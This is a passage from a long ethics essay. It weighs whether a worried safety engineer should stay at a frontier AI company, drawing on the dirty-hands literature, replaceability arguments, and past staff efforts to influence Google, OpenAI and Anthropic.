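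The engineer does differ from George in one respect. The older chemist wants George in the post because he would do the research with less zeal, so George would be there mainly to keep out someone keener. The engineer's job is to find the faults that frighten her, and she tries to do it well, so her work may express her commitment rather than betray it. George's case is closer to that of a capability researcher who fears the project but takes a post on it to keep out an enthusiast who might otherwise get it. Integrity cannot settle every case, though. If George's refusal would really lead to everyone's death, few people would think his convictions justified it, and Williams does not say how much would have to depend on George before the answer changed.

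### Whether one act can be right and wrong

If the politician ought to have ordered the torture, it is hard to see how ordering it can have been wrong. The philosopher Kai Nielsen called the idea of dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. In his view, the politician does the right thing by choosing the lesser of two evils, and will feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists, who think some acts are forbidden whatever the results, also see no paradox, because they would say he should not have given the order.

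Walzer replies by looking at how people defend themselves when they break a moral rule. Someone who offers an excuse admits having done wrong, while someone who offers a justification denies it. Hamlet does both when he says "I must be cruel only to be kind", since he expects good to come of his cruelty but still calls it cruelty. People who break a serious rule for good reasons talk the same way, as though the rule still held. A utilitarian can answer that the guilt they feel is a useful habit because it makes people slow to break rules. Walzer responds that a man who believed only that his guilt was useful would be unlikely to go on feeling it.

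All this shows that people feel guilty after justified acts, which Nielsen never denied. A better reply is that the politician has wronged his prisoner, who can demand an explanation and perhaps compensation even if every impartial judge agrees with the order. The politician can have acted rightly, in that he chose correctly among the courses open to him, and still have wronged the prisoner, in that he now owes him something. Walzer mentions a similar suggestion by Robert Nozick, that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. This is weaker than Walzer's own claim that the politician is guilty, but it is enough for the engineer's case. She may owe something to the people her company endangers even if she was right to stay.

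### Whether guilt flatters the guilty

People can also use talk of dirty hands to make themselves look noble. Walzer saw this danger in the sociologist Max Weber's picture of the good politician, who knowingly does evil and suffers for it ever after. This "suffering servant", Walzer writes, lies and sends others to their deaths, then tells us that we can't know how much he suffers. Walzer agrees that we can't, because the politician himself decides how much he must suffer. An AI executive who speaks gravely in interviews about the risk of extinction and then returns to the race invites the same suspicion.

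Walzer thinks other people should have some say in the penalty. He prefers the outlook of Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept execution, though he finds it extreme. He likens it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, proposed a milder penalty, saying that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps abstain from communion for three years. But Walzer admits that hardly anyone punishes officials for wrongs of this kind, and some of his critics argue that it would be unfair to punish a person for doing what was necessary.

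Tillyris argues in *Dirty Hands and Suffering* that a politician who does not suffer over dirty-handed acts is not a bad politician for that reason. This seems right, since people can easily fake suffering and others can't measure it. Later conduct is better evidence of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that anyone who pleads necessity has a duty to help change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary. An AI executive who says competition forces him to run a terrible risk, while his lobbyists oppose every law that would restrain both him and his competitors, gives the public good reason to disbelieve him.

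### An employee nobody elected

Walzer thinks the problem of dirty hands is most dramatic in politics because politicians act in other people's name while also serving themselves, and because they rule over those people and use violence against them. Little of this applies to the safety engineer. Her chief executive comes closer, because he endangers everyone for what he says is their own good, relying on a confidence in his own judgment that Walzer thought presumptuous in anyone.

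No one elected either of them. A candidate who asks for votes commits himself to trying to win, and an official who keeps his hands clean may fail in the duties of his office. The engineer has made no such commitment to the public, so she would not be failing it by refusing. Walzer thinks that most people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, and an outsider with an offer from the company can use that right to turn the job down. Some philosophers argue that voters share the guilt of leaders they have authorized, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts doubt on this because many voters would have forbidden the act. Nobody outside the company authorized the engineer, so she can't pass any of her guilt on to the public.

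Even "dirty" may be too strong a word for the engineer's hands. Jennifer Rubenstein has written about aid agencies in places such as Congo's refugee camps, where armed factions exploit the food and medicine the agencies bring. If the agencies leave, they abandon people in need, but if they stay, they help prolong the fighting. Rubenstein calls their hands "spattered" because other people do most of the wrong. Like the agencies, the engineer intends no harm, and others misuse her work. But she works for the company and is supposed to help it release its models, whereas the agencies don't work for the factions. The capability researcher who joins to keep an enthusiast out of the job builds the dangerous system himself, so his hands are dirty in the full sense.

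The same entry discusses whether someone might join an unjust war to make it more restrained. One recruit seems unlikely to do enough good to outweigh the wrongs he would have to commit or condone. The case is different for a conscript, who did not choose to be there and can try to limit the damage while he looks for a way out. An engineer who joined her company before it turned dangerous has something of the conscript's excuse, but someone who applies this year, knowing what the chief executive thinks, does not.

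An AI employee may also grow rich by staying. Walzer's politician can't serve the public without serving himself, since success brings him power and glory, which is one reason people distrust him. If an engineer owns shares in a company that is about to list on the stock market, as Anthropic plans to, she may keep a fortune by deciding that her conscience requires her to stay. The money doesn't make her choice wrong, because if her work reduces the danger, it does so whatever she earns. But it does make her account of her reasons less reliable, even to herself. She could ask whether she would do the same job for what the research institute has offered her, because if she wouldn't, the lesser-evil argument is not what keeps her there.

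Leaders who race because they fear worse rivals might appeal to Walzer more directly. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed dirty hands only when a community faced something like its own death, as he thought Britain did early in the Second World War. The replacement of humans by AI would meet that threshold. But the argument helps a company only if its racing makes replacement less likely, and every company that enters the race gives the others another reason to hurry.

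### Inside and outside the large technology firms

In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher (2023) applied the phrase "dirty hands" to the technology industry. They imagine an ethicist who discovers that AI is doing harm and has to choose between allying with the big technology companies and avoiding any reliance on them. The methods most likely to get the ethicist a hearing may also strengthen what she wants to change. The paper doesn't discuss whether a wrong remains after a justified choice.

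They argue that an ethicist inside a company can persuade the people with power directly, without a public fight. She might even act as a "parasite", using the company's resources while giving back as little as possible. But she also makes its products more attractive and its image more respectable, which they call ethics-washing, and she loses credibility if she doesn't act on her own principles. It also wouldn't make sense for every critic to follow her example, because that would make the companies stronger.

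An ethicist outside the company avoids these drawbacks and is freer to imagine radical change, while insiders tend to focus on minor problems and adopt the company's way of thinking. But an outsider may end up lonely and ignored. Full independence is also hard to find, because technology companies fund many universities and institutes. Sætra and colleagues conclude that a mix of insiders and outsiders is desirable, but that outside work and stronger government regulation are essential.

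They have in mind problems such as the collection of personal data, and only some of their reasons apply to human replacement. The worry about ethics-washing does, because a press office can answer questions about its chief executive's hopes by mentioning his safety team. So does the worry about minor problems, because an insider can spend years on faults that annoy customers while nobody studies how to regain control of a system. The argument about everyone joining works less well. If every worried engineer stayed, the company would have all their skill and good reputations, but if they all left, only people who weren't worried would test the models.

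Time also matters more, because nobody can reverse extinction, whereas a legislature can restrict data collection years after it began and still do much good. This strengthens the case for having someone inside who can get a test done before the next release. It also strengthens the case for regulation, since an insider has no power over her company's rivals.

Sætra and colleagues suggest that the engineer imagine raising her worst concern with her managers, then in public, and ask whether the company would act, ignore her or punish her. Google, for example, seemingly forced out the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru after she wrote about the dangers of large language models.

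### What an insider would owe

If the engineer stays and accepts that helping the company wrongs people who never agreed to the danger, she owes those people candour about the project. Her contract may forbid her to reveal test results, and whether to break it in an emergency is a separate question. But she can give her own estimate of the risk, as Hubinger did while working at Anthropic, and she should do so without waiting for a journalist to ask. Candour also means admitting her own part. Walzer describes firing squads that load some rifles with blanks, so that no man knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If a man who believes the prisoner is innocent takes comfort from this, Walzer says, his belief can't be serious. An engineer takes the same comfort if she tells herself that somebody else's report probably let the dangerous model through.

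She should also refuse to praise the project. She can truthfully say that a particular test was thorough, but she should not tell graduates that the company is the best place to make AI safe if she thinks it may be helping to end human control. If the sales staff quote her reports, she can insist that they also mention any unrepaired faults. She may lose a promotion or some goodwill, but that is a small loss compared with the danger she says she is there to reduce.

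Finally, she should be ready to answer for her choice later, to a court, an inquiry or the public. She can keep a dated record as she works, covering the releases she helped through as well as those she delayed, so that her account is less selective than Lösener's memoir. She would still owe this account if the models turned out to be harmless. Walzer rejects the view that a good outcome clears whoever took the risk. He writes that history "has no powers of absolution", since actual outcomes have many causes and may be a matter of luck. She might also give away whatever she earned beyond the institute's salary. Nobody could demand this, but it would be a visible penalty and would remove the most obvious reason to doubt her motives for staying.

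## Whether someone worse would take the post

Luban doubted Bernhard Lösener's claim that a party fanatic would have replaced him, but people who stay in a bad organization often make some version of it. The safety engineer also needs it to justify staying. If an equally skilled and worried tester would replace her next month, the company's models would be about as dangerous without her, however good her tests are.

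Replaceability concerns whether someone else would do a person's work if she left, and with what result. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't taken the job, a slightly less efficient person would have saved nine, so her presence saves one extra life a week. MacAskill makes the same comparison for harmful jobs. An engineer at a petrochemical company helps to speed up climate change, but she makes other people worse off only if the company emits more with her than it would have with her replacement. He did not extend this defence to careers he called reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

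It is hard to estimate how much difference someone makes by taking a post that another person would otherwise fill. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the replacement leaves a job that somebody else then fills, which sets off a chain of moves, each with its own effects. 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit Todd founded with MacAskill, made replaceability one of its early ideas but later gave it less weight. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) argued that employers often can't find a suitable substitute, and that the person they offer a job to is usually the best candidate, so she will do more good in a good job, and more harm in a bad one, than her replacement would. The organization apologized for having presented the idea too simply and admitted that it had used it as a partial defence of potentially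 harmful jobs.

### Three comparisons

Someone who says "if I leave, they'll hire someone worse" assumes that she would leave quietly and that the company would fill the post. But the company may leave the post empty, or she could resign publicly and say why. Whether she should stay depends on which of these alternatives she compares it with.

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the company adopts the safety engineer's measures, and that the measures would cut the risk of human replacement by 0.5 percentage points. The expected cut is 0.1 points. The rest of her work, including the repairs that help releases go ahead, adds 0.05 points of risk. Staying therefore cuts the risk by 0.05 points, or one chance in two thousand. If replacement meant extinction, that would save four million lives in expectation.

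A less determined substitute gets the measures adopted only 5 per cent of the time, for an expected cut in risk of 0.025 points. His routine work helps the releases along as much as hers did, adding 0.05 points, so hiring him raises the risk by 0.025 points compared with leaving the post empty. This assumes that an empty post has no effect on the risk, because the company neither slows down without a tester nor releases models that a tester would have stopped. If a public resignation cuts the risk by 0.06 points, by alerting legislators or encouraging colleagues to speak up, and the company then hires the substitute, the net cut is 0.06 minus 0.025, or 0.035 points.

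| What she does | Cut in risk if the company adopts her measures 20% of the time | Cut in risk at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Leaves quietly, post filled | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Leaves quietly, post empty | 0 | 0 |
| Resigns in public, post filled | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Resigns in public, post empty | 0.06 | 0.06 |

At an adoption rate of 20 per cent, staying is better than a quiet departure whether or not the company fills the post. Staying is also better than a public resignation if the company fills the post (0.05 against 0.035), but worse if the post stays empty (0.05 against 0.06). If she doesn't know what the company will do, she should stay only if she thinks the chance that it will hire someone is above 40 per cent. At an adoption rate of 15 per cent, a public resignation is the best option whether or not the company replaces her.

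The engineer can't estimate her adoption rate as precisely as this requires. Over twenty proposals, the difference between 20 and 15 per cent is one proposal, so counting one that the company would have adopted anyway could reverse the answer. She is also likely to overestimate her own rate and underestimate the substitute's, since both errors make her look better.

People who worry about their successors tend to overlook that a better substitute strengthens the case for leaving. If the substitute were exactly as good as she is, her public resignation would cut the risk by 0.06 and his work would cut it by another 0.05, together more than twice what she achieves by staying. An engineer who has trained a capable and worried deputy is therefore freer to go than one who has made herself indispensable. Her next job also matters. If her work at the research institute cut the risk by a further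 0.02 points, leaving in public would reduce it by 0.055 in total, compared with 0.05 for staying, even if the poor substitute replaced her.

An employee can partly check whether someone worse would take her post. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2015 that applicants ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. She can't ask that without hinting that she may leave, but she can find out how long the last vacancy on her team stayed open, who filled it, and whether that person's reports delayed anything.

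The number of worried colleagues matters too. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that ten concerned employees with a tiny budget could substantially reduce the danger from a company that otherwise neglects it. He usually advises people against leaving companies with very few safety staff, but says this reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic, which has many.

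### The advice of 80,000 Hours

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI companies and concluded "it's complicated". The organisation listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as one advantage. It thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many roles that did so, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. For people early in their careers, it gave more weight to skills, contacts and credentials than to the direct effects of the work.

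Some readers were unconvinced. One compared the question to whether people should work for an oil company, or join the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10 per cent chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In reply, 80,000 Hours said that a leading and careful AI project could substantially reduce the danger to humanity, and that it did not think this was true of oil companies or the bomb.

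In August 2024, 80,000 Hours rewrote its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The current version reaches the same verdict but gives stronger warnings. It says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and that people must actually be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is harmful. It no longer lists shaping the company's approach as an advantage. Wanting to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways.

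This change counts against an outsider who wants to join the safety engineer's company mainly to moderate it. It counts less against the engineer, whose job is one of the four kinds that 80,000 Hours still singles out as promising: technical safety research, governance, the design of company safety policies, and information security. The organization thinks people in these jobs can reduce the danger even if their employer as a whole increases it.

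The review also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. The companies pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests they are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably increases the amount of work done. The same may be true of safety staff, since 80,000 Hours says such roles can be very hard to fill. If so, the engineer's post is more likely to stay empty than she may suppose, which favours a public resignation in the invented example.

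The advice matters because the organization also sends people to these employers. A July 2024 forum post, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and argued that groups concerned with doing good should stop giving it free help. Two years later, 80,000 Hours moved its board further towards AI by removing senior and mid-career jobs that don't concern transformative AI, according to its post *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). The review predates this policy and describes the industry in summer 2024, when it counted xAI only as a contender. Readers who rely on it to tell careful companies from careless ones should look for newer evidence.

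### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger that AI systems might seize power. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its chatbot, Claude, should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic has no adequate plan for avoiding it. One commenter said the essay read like a full justification for not taking the job.

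Carlsmith took his post partly because he thinks the document could matter in ways nobody has yet foreseen, and that his background suits him unusually well to work on it. The second reason implies that the next candidate would do the work less well. But he admits that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would help little. He also wants to see up close how companies make the decisions he had been writing about from a distance.

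He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. When he imagines the industry without it, he feels worse. But he adds that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which is the point about chains of replacement on a larger scale. If its safety researchers would otherwise be working for governments or competitors, the world without Anthropic looks less bad.

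His decision doesn't depend on that judgment, however. As a first approximation, someone who joins an organization should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and Carlsmith says he knows people who are right to work at organizations he thinks are worse than Anthropic. The engineer can use this argument even if she thinks her company shouldn't exist, but she then has to show what her own work changes, because she can't rely on the company's merits.

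Carlsmith took some precautions that other employees could copy. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he wrote that losing the ability to publish roughly what he wants would be a strong reason to leave. He also described his disagreements with the company, so that readers could see how far he was endorsing it by joining. He was less strict about money. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone who would help to judge Claude should own shares that might lose value if he judged it unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and might give them up later.

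On the whole he makes a reasonable case for trying the job, and he claims no more than that. He says the most likely reason he would leave is that he could do better work elsewhere. That will be harder for him to judge than whether he has lost the freedom to publish, because most of the people around him will believe that the work at Anthropic is important.

### Remmelt Ellen's case against safety research at these companies

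Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours both assume that good safety work at these companies reduces the danger. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI, denies this in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). He gives four reasons, and each would change a number in the engineer's example.

Ellen thinks general methods for containing AI systems will not work, because he thinks researchers can't catch up with the complexity of the systems their colleagues are enlarging. If he is right, her measures would cut the risk by far less than 0.5 points. He thinks safety work feeds into more powerful products, because customers want obedient models and because a report on a dangerous ability may inspire somebody to build it. He also claims that companies use their safety teams to impress recruits, politicians and customers. If either claim is true, her other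 work adds more than 0.05 points of risk. He expects competition to make managers move researchers to product work they never signed up for, which would lower the 20 per cent chance that the company adopts her measures.

These reasons differ in strength. Even 80,000 Hours concedes that safety techniques can speed up the field, though it still guesses that much safety research reduces risk on balance. Its example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which made them easier to control and arguably sped up progress in general. Ellen's claim that containment is impossible would settle the matter if true, but he asserts it in a sentence and leaves the argument to other writings. His evidence that managers reassign researchers includes a third-hand rumour about Google DeepMind that he says he couldn't confirm.

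Even a modest version of his case is a problem for the engineer. Suppose her measures cut the risk by 0.1 points instead of 0.5. At a 20 per cent adoption rate, the expected cut is 0.02 points, and her other work adds 0.05, so by staying she increases the danger by 0.03 points. The substitute would increase it by 0.045. It would still be true that someone worse would take the post, but she would be making the world more dangerous than if nobody held it.

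When a reader asked Ellen whether a worse person in the job would really be better, he answered that he would prefer "less talented sketchy-looking people" to join these companies. Less talented people would get less done. But his main point was that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups together stopped recommending these employers and explained why, a great many people would realize that the work might need to be restricted. Comparing one person with their replacement misses this effect because it assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

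Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, disagreed with Ellen, arguing that some readers' best step was to work at an AI company, even outside safety. Another commenter argued that the companies may well build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) whether or not worried people work there, so it is better if they do. He also said that a capabilities engineer who voices fears is harder to dismiss than a safety researcher, because raising such fears is part of the researcher's job. He added that beliefs within an organization tend to converge, so a persuasive employee who is worried can change colleagues' minds.

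But convergence works in both directions, and a newcomer among a thousand colleagues is more likely to adopt their views than to change them. 80,000 Hours itself warns that employees may come to take the risks less seriously for social reasons. The commenter's argument is better suited to a company where some staff already share her worries than to one where she would be the only worried employee.

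### "Someone else would do it"

The moral objection to relying on replaceability is that people are still responsible for what they do, even if someone else would have done it. In its 2015 retraction, 80,000 Hours argued that if a hitman is about to shoot a man, it would still be wrong for someone else to shoot him a moment earlier. In its review of AI jobs, it says that someone who believes her work would be harmful overall has a strong common-sense reason not to do it, even if it would get done anyway.

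MacAskill's defence of the petrochemical engineer survives the original hitman example. He says that taking a harmful job can be in the interests of everyone it supposedly harms if the replacement would have harmed them more, but the hitman's victim is only shot a moment earlier and gains nothing. Suppose instead that a hitman accepts a contract because he knows the next man on the list tortures his victims. This victim does gain, yet most people would still call it murder. MacAskill doesn't defend hitmen, but who ends up worse off can't by itself explain why this killing is wrong. Part of the explanation must be that the hitman commits the central wrong himself, even if someone else would have done it.

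The safety engineer is less directly involved in the central wrong than a hitman is. The capability researcher who takes a post to keep out an enthusiast is much more directly involved than the engineer, because he makes the dangerous model. If he is the better researcher, as his job offer suggests, he may bring about the danger sooner than the enthusiast would have. He could avoid this by deliberately working badly, but then he would be defrauding his employer and misleading any colleague who relied on his results about how safe they were.

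For the engineer, much depends on whether her work does more good than harm compared with an empty desk. In the original example it does, because staying cuts the risk by 0.05 points. She does not need the substitute to justify her work, although she still has to compare it with what she could do by leaving. In the modest version of Ellen's case, her work adds to the danger, and the prospect of a worse substitute is her only defence. Someone who counts only results would still tell her to stay, because she adds 0.03 points of risk and the substitute would add 0.045, a difference that comes to 1.2 million lives in expectation if replacement means extinction. But she is more certain of the harm she adds than of the harm she prevents, which depends on how an unknown person would behave. The older chemist at least knew who would get the job if George refused it. Unless she also knows who would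 replace her, she should refuse work that she thinks is harmful in itself.

### Careful companies and careless ones

Leaders who race because they fear worse rivals make the same argument about their companies. They add that only a leading firm can influence the others, so a careful firm has to build the technology it fears. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of developing it, and that the only viable justification is the possibility that someone else will develop it instead.

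According to 80,000 Hours, a careful company that led the field could test for dangers and warn the public credibly, share safety research on the most advanced models, and lobby for useful laws. Its best example is the policy Anthropic adopted in 2023, which required stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within a year, apparently under its influence. This is some evidence that a leading company can raise standards among its rivals, though the policies were voluntary, and Carlsmith notes that companies can revise them when competition gets harder.

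The analogy between a company and an employee is weaker than it looks, because an employee who takes a post usually keeps somebody else out of it, but a new AI company doesn't keep any other company out of the race. By Musk's account, founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google helped to speed AI up. Ellen asked whether OpenAI's haste in releasing ChatGPT had prevented Google from starting new AI projects. He also observed that staff at all three leading companies could tell themselves that they must hurry because others are less cautious, although the companies are competing with each other.

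The argument depends on how much a careful company's entry hurries its rivals, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose that careless companies, left to themselves, would build powerful AI with a 20 per cent chance of human replacement. A careful company joins them and has one chance in four of getting there first, which would lower the chance of replacement to 12 per cent. But its presence makes its rivals hurry, which raises the chance to 22 per cent if one of them wins. The overall chance is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 22, or 19.5 per cent, slightly better than before. If the hurry adds three points instead of two, the overall chance is 20.25 per cent, and the careful company has made things worse. Founders can't measure how much their entry will hurry others, and they have a strong interest in thinking it is very little.

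The careful company must also behave differently from its rivals when it matters. Carlsmith says he is wary of hopes that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at significant commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who stressed that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic, has said he would stop if a company had an AI that could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or merely make them laugh. Companies will probably be in that uncertain position most of the time, and if all of them follow his rule, each may keep going because it doubts that the others would stop.

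Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. One response is that a company should act as it wants every company to act, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to charge ahead even if everyone else agreed to hold back, so a careful company's restraint wouldn't lead them to do the same. This is a good reason not to expect much from one company stopping alone, but it is no reason to match the fastest competitor's pace or to oppose a law that would stop them all. Carlsmith wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

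The engineer's chief executive can't use the company-level argument. He can say that a rival would build the same technology, but he can't claim to be the careful alternative when he would welcome the outcome a careful company is supposed to prevent. The engineer can still defend her own post by pointing to what her tests change. If she believes her company has sped up the race without making its rivals more careful, she should tell the job candidates she interviews that she would rather the company didn't exist.

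## What insiders have changed at AI companies

In the invented example, the safety engineer had a 20 per cent chance of getting the company to adopt her measures. Nobody has measured the real figure. But since 2018 employees, safety teams and directors at AI companies have tried several times to change something important, and enough is public to see roughly what they achieved. For each attempt, one can ask what the insiders wanted, who could grant it, what that person conceded, how long the concession lasted, and whether the insiders caused it. The last is the hardest to establish, because a company that gives way to its staff usually has other reasons too.

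### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people influence a failing organization in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had wondered why the Nigerian railways served their customers badly even though trucks competed for the same freight. He concluded that the managers hardly minded losing customers because the state covered the railways' losses, and that the customers who left first were the ones who would have complained loudest.

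Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting from within "voice". He argued that voice works best when people are able to leave and the managers know it. But if leaving is too easy, people go at the first disappointment instead of staying to argue. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organization, makes people try voice before leaving. Members therefore have the most influence when they are loyal but their managers believe they might leave.

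The safety engineer's job offer strengthens her position only if her managers suspect she has one and would struggle to replace her. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described similar pressure on companies from people who turn down their job offers. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a motive to believe this because it supports his case for racing. Zvi points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice he doesn't care much about.

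Hirschman saw that people can't escape an organization's output by leaving if that output affects everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Similarly, someone who quits an AI company will have to live with whatever it builds, so her real choice is between objecting from inside and from outside. Hirschman warned that such people can stay too long, because the worse the organization gets, the less they feel able to leave.

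### Google's military work

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Early in 2018, many Google employees learned that their company was working on it. More than 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

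In June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. He gave the signers less than they wanted, because he also said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

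The employees almost certainly caused this. According to press reports at the time, Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Giving way was also cheap. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a small sum for Google, although managers had hoped it would lead to much more.

Google did not go back to the Maven contract, but its weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025, and two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI. The staff had changed what Google did for some years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

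Staff at Google and OpenAI tried again in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand people signed a new letter asking the leaders of both companies to refuse together. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers said that the Pentagon was trying to get the same concessions from Google and OpenAI by making each afraid that the other would give in. But TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the Pentagon had by then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing, and that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. Google could give up a small contract in 2018 and lose little, but by 2026 a company that refused could expect the government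 to punish it and a competitor to take the work.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had the legal power to do this without anyone else's approval.

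Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

OpenAI's employees won more, and faster, than any other group of AI employees. They did it by combining a demand with a credible threat to leave, as Hirschman described. But they used their power to restore a leader the board had removed. They also had money at stake, since many of them would have been able to sell stock in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

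It is not clear that the board acted out of fear of AI. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a board would fare if it publicly dismissed a chief executive for endangering humanity. It does show that a board's legal authority has little force if the staff can leave together and someone will hire them. Directors who wanted to halt a dangerous project would need the support of much of the staff before they acted.

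Hirschman's railway example may help explain why OpenAI's staff were so united behind Altman. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers had left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, so they were not there to argue when the board fired Altman three years later. Nobody knows whether they would have sided with the board.

### Promises of resources and restraint

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. This was a large concession to the people most worried about the technology, and they probably did much to bring it about, since Sutskever was one of them and was also the company's chief scientist.

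The promise was looser than it sounded. If the company's computing power grew fourfold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 5 per cent of the new total, and OpenAI had not said how much the team would get in any given year. Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to its share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike, who resigned that month along with Sutskever, also said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team, ending the arrangement after ten months.

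In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. An employee who thought they had fallen behind could cite the policy and demand a pause. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

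That condition may seldom hold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Outsiders don't know how many employees argued against the change or whether any won amendments to it. Either way, staff lost the policy's most useful part, a rule that applied even when following it hurt the company.

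Google's weapons pledge, OpenAI's promise of computing power and Anthropic's promise to pause failed for similar reasons. Each company had made its promise on its own, could withdraw it the same way, and found it harder to keep as competition grew. An insider who wins a promise should therefore ask who could enforce it if the leaders changed their minds.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August it had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories warned that AI research might soon become automated and advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance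 tools" for pacing this work.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Meta declined to comment when CNN asked, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. But the signers had not asked their employers for anything. Only governments could grant the request, so a company could endorse it without delaying its next model.

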